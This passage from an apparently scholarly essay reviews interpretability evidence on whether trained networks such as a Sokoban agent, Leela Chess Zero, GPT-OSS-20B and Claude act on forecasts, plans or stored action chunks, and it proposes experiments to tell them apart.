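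Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to study people. Participants learned two sequences, one ending in $10 and the other in $1, and then relearned only the second half of each. For some participants, the two final rewards had been swapped. For others, the rewards were unchanged, but each middle state now led to the other sequence's ending. Everyone then chose between the two starting points. A cached-value learner would choose wrongly in both conditions, a planner would choose correctly in both, and a learner using a successor representation would choose correctly only when the rewards had been swapped. People adapted to both changes but did significantly better with swapped rewards, which suggests that they combined planning with stored predictions.

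A trained network's sensitivity to devaluation is evidence that it uses a prediction of the outcome, but not that it plans. To find out whether the network retrieves a stored prediction or computes a new one, researchers have to change the route to the outcome as well as the outcome's value.

### Plans in Sokoban

The best evidence that a policy acts on its forecasts comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle in which Taufeeque and colleagues decoded a critic's estimate. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent trained for 250 million steps without an explicit model of the game. Each of its three recurrent layers runs three times (three "ticks") before every move and holds 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board.

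For every square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never", and both came from what the agent went on to do. The box-push label is closer to an outcome than the step label because it describes an effect on the world.

Their main probes, called "1×1" probes, read only the 32 numbers for the square being labelled. Accuracy would be misleading because most squares are labelled "never", so they used the F1 score. This score falls with both false alarms and missed cases, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Averaged over the five labels, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's steps and 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes, depending on the layer. The same probes on the raw input scored 0.23 for steps and 0.25 for pushes.

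That baseline is bound to be poor, since the raw description of one empty square contains nothing about the boxes around it. When Bush and colleagues let the probes read a 3 × 3 block of squares, the scores for the raw input rose to about 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the scores of about 0.89 and 0.94 for the network's activations. A linear probe can therefore read much of the plan from single squares of the network's map, but can't easily compute it from the raw input for nearby squares.

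The network seems to encode its plan by square ("a box leaves this square to the right") rather than by time step ("the fourth move is right"). Probes that read a whole layer to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows to watch the plans form. Several chains of arrows grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they met. In some levels, an early chain ran through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box to push it, and a longer route replaced that chain a few ticks later. In others, two chains led to the same target until one moved to a free target.

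These are selected examples, but two measurements support them. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded plan predicted its later behaviour more accurately. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without waiting, but needed three steps of waiting to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors, as we would expect if it has to extend the plan back from the far end before the plan can affect the first move.

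A fixed successor representation would not improve if the agent waited, because it has nothing left to compute. It also would not adjust when the route changes, but this agent's plan often did. In five examples, a new wall appeared partway through the level and blocked a box's planned route, and the agent formed another route each time. In five more, a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, but the agent changed its plan in only three. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops searching, which would be a mild form of running a sequence without revising it.

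To test whether the plans guide behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction vector to the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route.

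| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, perhaps because almost any disturbance can put the agent off the short route. The probe vectors were much more reliable, and after the edit the decoded plan usually followed the long route too. Damage to the network can't easily explain this, since an edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. Similar edits also helped the agent solve some of the corridor levels it normally failed.

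The Sokoban agent predicts where boxes will go, and changing the prediction changes what it does. We don't know whether its behaviour also depends on the value of the outcome, because a box on any target always gave the same reward. Researchers could train the agent with red and blue targets and a signal that shows when one colour gives no reward, then use that signal for a colour that had always been rewarded. If the agent is goal-directed, its arrows should move to the other colour. If the arrows moved but the agent kept pushing boxes to the unrewarded targets, its plan would no longer control its behaviour.

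### Maps and plans in a language model

The evidence from language models is weaker so far. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B text drawings of grids with walls and a goal, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model reasoned in writing before each move.

Probes were trained to identify the contents of any square from the model's activations and the square's coordinates, to test whether the activations encode a map of the grid. On 11 × 11 grids, using activations from just before the reasoning, a small neural network probe was 75.7% accurate and a linear probe 39.1%. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but showed walls poorly. With activations from after the reasoning, accuracy across grids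 fell from about 75% to about 60%.

Information about the next move changed in the opposite direction. A separate decoder predicted up to ten coming moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting longer sequences, though the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The rate for random guessing would be 0.1%, but routes often run straight, so repeating one direction five times would probably be more accurate than guessing randomly. The model may also have written down its next move by the end of its reasoning, so the decoder could be picking up that text.

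Arghal and colleagues next compared the model's moves with the map decoded by the probe. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which they interpret as the model acting sensibly on an imprecise picture of the world. Chance must explain part of this result. If the goal lies up and to the right in an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal, so a move that is wrong on the true map will often be right on an inaccurate one. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Errors in the decoded map may therefore reflect the probe's limits more than the model's mistaken beliefs.

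Arghal and colleagues' attempt at a causal test mostly failed. They moved the agent or the goal, then copied activations between the original and altered grids. Copying one layer at a time changed the model's move in none of 456 runs. Copying all layers at once did change it, but doing so at the grid description is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid. The information may be spread over many layers, as they suggest, or the model may use something other than what the probes decode. The decoded map and plan therefore have no demonstrated effect on behaviour, unlike the arrows in Sokoban.

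One behavioural result from Arghal and colleagues looks more like a habit. In grids where the model needed a key to open a door, it collected the key every time. In grids with a key but no door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it took that route 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned an association in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games.

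A key without a door resembles a devalued pellet, but this wasn't a devaluation test. The model hadn't earned reward for keys in this task, and the prompt still explained that keys unlock doors. The probes didn't cover keys, so it would be worth checking whether the model's activations distinguish a useful key from a useless one in the runs where it collects the useless one.

### Looking ahead in chess and verse

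A network that receives a single chess position can forecast moves that haven't been made yet. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy of Leela Chess Zero without its usual external search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. Each puzzle had a single best line, starting with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move.

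The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela preferred a different move. They then copied one square's activations from the altered position into the original. Patching the square where Leela's second move would land, in layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the largest effect of any other square averaged 0.55.

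They also traced how the later move influences the earlier one. An attention head carries information between positions in a transformer's input, here between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe modelled on this head predicted where the later move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

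Another edit bears more directly on outcomes. It targets other heads, which follow the moves of a particular type of piece, such as a knight or a rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from carrying information out of the later move's landing square, the log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network evidently uses information about what the piece would do on that square, such as give checkmate.

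Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position, so a forecast found in sharp tactical puzzles may not affect its moves in ordinary play.

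Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar forecast of words in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active. Without intervention, the model ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it ended the line with "habit", and when they also added a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green". The earlier words in the line changed to fit the new ending, so the forecast guided the choice of those words too.

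In both cases the network seems to choose an earlier step partly because of a later one, but neither experiment changed the value of the later step. This would be easy to try with verse by asking for a second line that doesn't rhyme and checking whether the rhyming word is still active and still shapes the line.

### A correct forecast that loses to something else

The closest known case of an accurate forecast that fails to determine the action also comes from Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies the network's policy output to its intermediate layers to find which move the network would make if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

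The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Probes identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The value output also gave the position after the winning move a better chance than the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of cases. This is weaker evidence because the network received each resulting position as a new input, so the policy may not have had those values available when it chose the move.

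A general preference for safety seems to have overridden the correct solutions. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Steering one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. But on a broader set of puzzles, the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so it may make bold moves more likely in general, as well as recovering solutions that the preference for safety had blocked.

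Unlike Maia-2's predicted blunders, these errors depart from the training target. Leela's policy learns to match the output of a search, and when the experimenters ran that search on the lost puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. The positions had probably never come up in training. A tendency that usually works seems to have carried over to positions where it doesn't, much as a habit would.

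The forecast still pushed the network toward the right move, but it was outweighed. Cutting the look-ahead connection in layer 12 lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the lost puzzles. No outcome had been devalued either, so the caution that prevailed could be a cached value, a learned preference or a value-free habit.

To show a real disconnection, researchers would need a briefly trained copy and a long-trained copy of a network that has learned to press for both pellets and juice. After they devalue the pellets, the long-trained copy should keep pressing for them with feedback withheld, while a probe fitted beforehand still decodes "pellet" as the outcome of pressing. It should also refuse pellets when it can take juice instead, which would confirm that the devaluation worked. Finally, the researchers would patch the forecast of a pellet into a trial where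 pressing brings juice. This should reduce pressing in the briefly trained copy, confirming that the patch reaches a forecast the network can use, but have no effect on the long-trained copy.

No published study appears to have found this combination. The forecasts that researchers edited in Sokoban and chess networks, and in Claude as it wrote verse, affected behaviour. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching single layers had no effect, and no one has shown that the decoded forecast ever guided the model's moves.

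## Stored action sequences in trained policies

The Sokoban agent usually found another route when a wall blocked its planned one, so the moves that probes decoded from it were part of a plan it could revise. An agent running an action chunk may also contain information about its next moves, but it makes them regardless of what happens along the way. According to the chunking account, the agent considers an outcome's value when it selects the sequence, but not at the steps within it.

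### Evidence from rats and people

Balleine and Dezfouli cite an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, who trained rats on two sequences of responses. When the outcome of one sequence lost its value, the rats performed that sequence less often, yet the individual responses seemed unaffected. This could happen if the rats performed the other sequence more often. Suppose pressing the left lever and then the right earns pellets, the reverse order earns sugar, and a rat performs each sequence 60 times. After the pellets lose their value, it performs the first sequence 20 times and the second 100 times, so it still presses each lever 120 times. An experimenter would therefore find a habit by counting presses but goal-directed control by counting sequences.

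The ordinary devaluation test is harder for the chunking account to explain. The pellet seems to be the outcome of the whole press-and-approach sequence, so a rat that no longer wants pellets shouldn't start it. Balleine and Dezfouli answer that the pellet may fall inside the sequence, where the rat doesn't evaluate it, for example if the chunk runs from the food tray back to the lever. This makes the account hard to refute, because moving the boundary can make it fit either result. Testing it requires independent evidence of where sequences begin and end.

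Some evidence for stored sequences comes from a later experiment by Ostlund's group, which separated lever presses followed immediately by an approach to the food tray from presses that weren't. Devaluing the food reduced the press-and-approach pairs less than the single presses. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that sequences of different actions also became habitual in rats when the task encouraged automatic performance.

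More direct evidence comes from two-stage choice tasks, in which the same first choice sometimes leads to an unexpected second screen. After a rewarded trial, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even on a different screen. They didn't do this when they changed their first choice, so they weren't simply carrying a preference from one screen to the other. They also responded faster when completing a sequence, in under 379 milliseconds compared with over 437 otherwise. Morris and Cushman found the same pattern of choices and speeds in 96 people, and Balleine and Dezfouli report that rats also repeat the second action.

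Recordings suggest that the brain handles the ends of an action sequence differently from the middle. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that habits depend on, as rats learned to run a T-shaped maze. At first, cells there were active throughout the run. With practice, many became most active at its beginning or end, and fewer were active in the middle. When the experimenters removed or greatly reduced the reward, the activity went back to roughly its untrained pattern. The trained pattern returned quickly once they restored the reward.

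Smith and Graybiel interpret this as a sign of chunking. The start and end of a run also differ from the middle in other ways, such as setting off and stopping, but this was also true of untrained rats, so the pattern's growth with practice is informative. The loss of the pattern doesn't show whether it depends on the reward's value, because the experimenters removed the reward instead of making it worthless, and the pattern may have faded because the rats learned from unrewarded runs. Smith and Graybiel also argue, from experiments in which they used light to control brain cells, that the brain can monitor a habit while it is running. If so, chunks may be easier to interrupt than the account implies.

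### A value-free reply

Balleine and Dezfouli use Ostlund's first experiment to argue against value-free habits. Devaluing the sequences' outcomes made the sequences less frequent, which shouldn't have happened if repetition alone had built them. But defenders of value-free habits also accept goal-directed control, so they can reply that goal-directed control selected the first action and repetition produced the rest.

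*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* gives a rule that would store action sequences. The pull toward an action is the fraction of times the agent has followed its last two actions, in that order, with that action. If a rat has pressed a lever and then turned left 100 times, and turned left again on 95 of them, the pull toward the second left turn is 0.95, regardless of the food it earned.

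The study tested the rule on 60 people, who had 600 milliseconds to press a key each time targets appeared on a screen. In some blocks the targets followed a repeating series of 12 positions. Occasionally two targets appeared, one with an 80% chance of reward and the other with a 20% chance. People chose the better target more often when it was also next in the series. Models that included the repetition rule predicted choices better than models with learned values alone (average scores of 43,330 and 44,306, where lower is better). For half the participants, there was substantial evidence that the series' influence changed when it conflicted with the goal, so a repeated sequence can influence a step without fully controlling it.

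The reply works for the steps inside a sequence, where a value-free chain and an action chunk are nearly the same. Balleine and Dezfouli themselves describe chunking as a process in which each response triggers the next. The accounts differ about the start of the sequence. If the agent selects a chunk as a unit, it should have a value for the whole sequence before it takes the first action, whereas with a value-free chain it needs at most a reason to take that action.

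### Four tests for a network

Suppose a network with a memory controls an agent in a small room. The agent starts at a lever, with a food tray two squares to the left in half the episodes and two squares to the right in the others. It learns to press, go left, go left and eat when the tray is on the left, and to press, go right, go right and eat when the tray is on the right.

An agent running a chunk has to track its position in the sequence. Researchers can test for this by showing the same blank screen at every step after the press and training a probe to read from the network's memory which step comes next. They should start the sequence at different times so that the probe can't succeed by reading the time elapsed in the episode. Even then, decoding the position doesn't show that the agent is running a chunk. Vandaele, Ottenheimer and Janak (2021), in *Dorsomedial Striatal Activity Tracks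 Completion of Behavioral Sequences in Rats*, decoded rats' progress through a run of at least five presses from a brain region that goal-directed control depends on. The rats had to monitor their own progress to earn the reward, so any successful strategy would have needed such a signal. A stronger test is to move the position in the agent's memory forward by one step after its first move left. An agent running a chunk should then skip the second move left and try to eat too early.

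To test whether the agent ignores new information, the experimenter can also move the tray from left to right just after the press, as in the earlier example with a rat. The agent is familiar with the view of the tray on either side from training, so it has a well-practised response to each.

| Step | Ordinary run | Step-by-step habit after the change | Chunk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press | Press | Press |
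| 2 | Left | Right | Left |
| 3 | Left | Right | Left |
| 4 | Eat | Eat | Tries to eat where there is no tray |

A step-by-step habit links each view to an action, so the new view sends the agent right. An agent that chooses each step by a cached value or a directly learned preference would also go right. The repetition rule can't determine the direction at step 2 from recent actions alone, because a press came before a left turn as often as before a right turn. An agent that keeps going left must have retained information from the start.

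Most networks will probably fall somewhere in between, and the size of the effect measures how far. Suppose the agent goes left at step 2 with probability 0.993 in an ordinary run and 0.27 after the change. These correspond to log odds of about 5 and −1. If the view contributes v and memory contributes m, and moving the tray only reverses the sign of v, then

m + v = 5

m − v = −1

so m = 2 and v = 3. A pure chunk would have v = 0 and a pure step-by-step habit m = 0. Repeating the measurement throughout a long stretch of behaviour could also locate the boundaries, because a new sequence should begin where the influence of memory drops and the current view decides.

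On this test, an agent that plans slowly could look like one running a chunk. The Sokoban agent planned better when it had extra time, so researchers should also make the tested agent wait a few steps after the tray moves. After the wait, an agent that was revising its plan should go right, while one that was running a chunk should resume where it stopped.

Activation patching can test whether the start of a sequence determines the rest. Researchers take the network's memory just after the press in a run with the tray on the left and copy it into a run with the tray on the right. If the agent then goes left twice and tries to eat, even though the tray is in view on the right, the copied memory carried the whole sequence. If it goes left once and turns back, the memory affected only the next step. A copied goal could also redirect the whole run, so researchers should repeat the patch with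 an obstacle in the way. An agent pursuing a goal should go around the obstacle, while an agent running a chunk should walk into it.

The remaining test is to edit the network to lower the value it assigns to the sequence, either before or after the press. As with the 40-cue agent, the edit should stop a chunk only if it is made before the press. Decoding value at each step is less informative, because a shared critic can make value decodable throughout the sequence. Researchers can also vary when the agent receives a signal that the food is worthless, which should likewise prevent a chunk only if it comes before the press.

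### Where a policy can keep its place

A policy without memory can't store a chunk internally. It computes π(a|s) from its current input alone, so if the input after the press matches one from an ordinary run with the tray on the right, the action probabilities must match too. The maze agent that sometimes ran to the empty corner chose each move from the current picture, so its runs couldn't have been stored sequences in this sense, no matter how much it had practised them.

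The input can make up for the missing memory if it carries traces of past actions. For instance, the lever might stay down after a press, or the network might receive the last few frames of a game. The network could then respond to those traces and produce what looks like a chunk. Erasing them, by raising the lever again, would break the sequence. (A network that outputs several moves at once could also run a chunk without remembering anything.)

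Each word a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the text is a record of its past actions. After "press, left", those two words alone may trigger another "left", even if the activations contained nothing about the rest of the sequence when the model wrote "press". A transformer can also draw on the activations it computed for earlier words, which may contain information that the text doesn't state, as when Claude's activations represented a rhyme before it started the line. Researchers can tell these routes apart by patching the earlier activations while leaving the text unchanged.

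The text also complicates the test in which the view changes, because editing the model's own words changes its record of what it has done. The test is cleaner with a model that uses tools, because its commands are actions and what the tools return are observations. Suppose long training has taught the model to search, open the first result, copy a figure and submit it. The experimenter can leave the search command unchanged but return a page that says the figure is out of date and gives the correct one. If the model still opens the first result and copies the old figure, it is behaving as if it were running a chunk, provided it can use such a notice in a less practised task.

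### Lasting targets in models that predict actions

The clearest multi-step units so far come from Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks to predict the next action of simulated agents that visited coloured locations in a given order. Some agents moved around a grid, and others controlled the joints of a four-legged robot. The training records contained no rewards and no labels showing which location an agent was heading for.

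Linear probes could still decode the current target in the grid task, and their confidence grew as the agent's movements provided more evidence. This gradual increase fits a network that infers where another agent is going. If the network had started its own stored action sequence, that sequence should have been decodable from its activations at the first step.

Kobayashi and colleagues then learned a separate matrix U for each target and used it to edit a layer's activations from e to e + Ue. While a target's edit was on, the network headed for that target. By switching edits on in the right order, the researchers got the network to complete series of targets that were longer than those it had trained on and in new orders. Edits near the middle of the network worked best.

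Each edit controls many steps, but the network still selects every movement using its current observations, which it needs to get around walls in new places. Kobayashi and colleagues call this a "closed-loop" policy. They also kept each edit on until the agent reached its target, so the experiment doesn't show that a single edit at the start would produce the remaining steps. The results are good evidence that a lasting target guides revisable steps, but they don't provide evidence for a chunk.

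In a further experiment, a second network learned when to change the edit, without being told the targets. It updated a code z, which determined the edit, by the rule

z ← βz′ + (1 − β)z

where z′ is a proposed new code and β is a number between 0 and 1. The network learned to keep β near 0 for long periods and raise it to nearly 1 when the target changed. Researchers could use such a switch to find the boundaries of sequences in other policies. But during this training the second network had access to the whole recorded run, including what came later, so the boundaries may partly reflect the structure of the records. They also depended on the first network having already learned to predict actions. When the two networks trained together, β usually rose once at the very beginning and never again.

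Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues used reward to train a policy that chose the codes, while everything else stayed fixed. This policy solved tasks on which ordinary reward training failed, because random actions succeeded only about once in a million attempts. Reward could now affect which target the agent pursued but not how the network moved toward it. The chunking account proposes the same division, but here the researchers built it in. Such an agent would be useful for testing value edits before and after a unit starts, because the unit's boundaries are known.

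### Decoding words before the model writes them

A language model's activations often contain information about words further ahead than the next one. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, studied this in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model completes a sentence about where Madison Square Garden is with "New York City". Pal and colleagues copied the activations for the last word of such a prompt, at one layer, into a run with an unrelated prompt, then checked whether the model predicted the original continuation. When they optimised the second prompt for this purpose, the model predicted the word after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for guessing from the preceding word alone.

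This resembles patching the start of a chunk, but Pal and colleagues supplied the original intervening words. To test for "York" they added "New" to the text, and to test for "City" they added "New York". Those words may have triggered what followed. A linear model given only the activations from a middle layer, without the intervening word, predicted the later word correctly about a quarter of the time. The activations therefore make later words more predictable, but the experiment doesn't show that they set off a sequence. Showing that would require the patched model to generate the whole phrase without being given the intervening words.

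Later words can be predictable even if the model does nothing to prepare for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching, where a model computes something useless for the next word because it will help with later ones, from breadcrumbs, where whatever helps with the next word happens to help with later ones too. An example of breadcrumbs is working out that a sentence is about New York, which helps a model predict both "New" and "York".

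Training normally uses errors on later words to also adjust the computations a model performs at earlier ones, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence while training GPT-2, a small language model. Its prediction error was 3.40, compared with 3.28 after normal training and 5.33 for a version that could see only the latest word. Without this influence, the model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Pre-caching was essential in an artificial task designed to require it, and mattered more in larger language models, with up to 2.8 billion weights.

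In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) removed features one at a time from Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the very next one. They also trained linear maps to predict words up to five places further ahead. The features with relatively large delayed effects contributed less to these maps than the others did. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result describes features on average, so it doesn't rule out planning in particular cases such as Claude's rhymes, where changing the planned word changed the line.

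A model can prepare for later words without having a plan. When Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching in tiny models trained on children's stories, the error rose from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than in GPT-2, but probes for grammar worked about as well as before. In one of their artificial tasks, the model had to mark each symbol that followed an "A" so that it could look those symbols up later. Such a mark helps with future words without specifying any of them, so it is neither a plan nor a chunk.

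The task also affects how far ahead the information reaches. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses what a model computes before it answers into a short code, then measures how much the code reveals about each later word. For text generated by an artificial grammar, the code was informative mainly about the next few words. For path-finding problems, it was also comparatively informative about distant steps. The paper interprets this as planning, which is plausible because the right first step can depend on the rest of the route. But the measure would also be high for a model that had memorised the route and would follow it regardless.

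To tell a plan from a memorised route, researchers could train a model on maps where a notice sometimes closes a road partway through an answer. They would then close a road on a route the model had written thousands of times and on one it had rarely written. If it found a detour on both, it was revising a plan. If it found one only on the rare route and continued along the closed road on the familiar one, it would be behaving like the people who repeated their second choice on the wrong screen.
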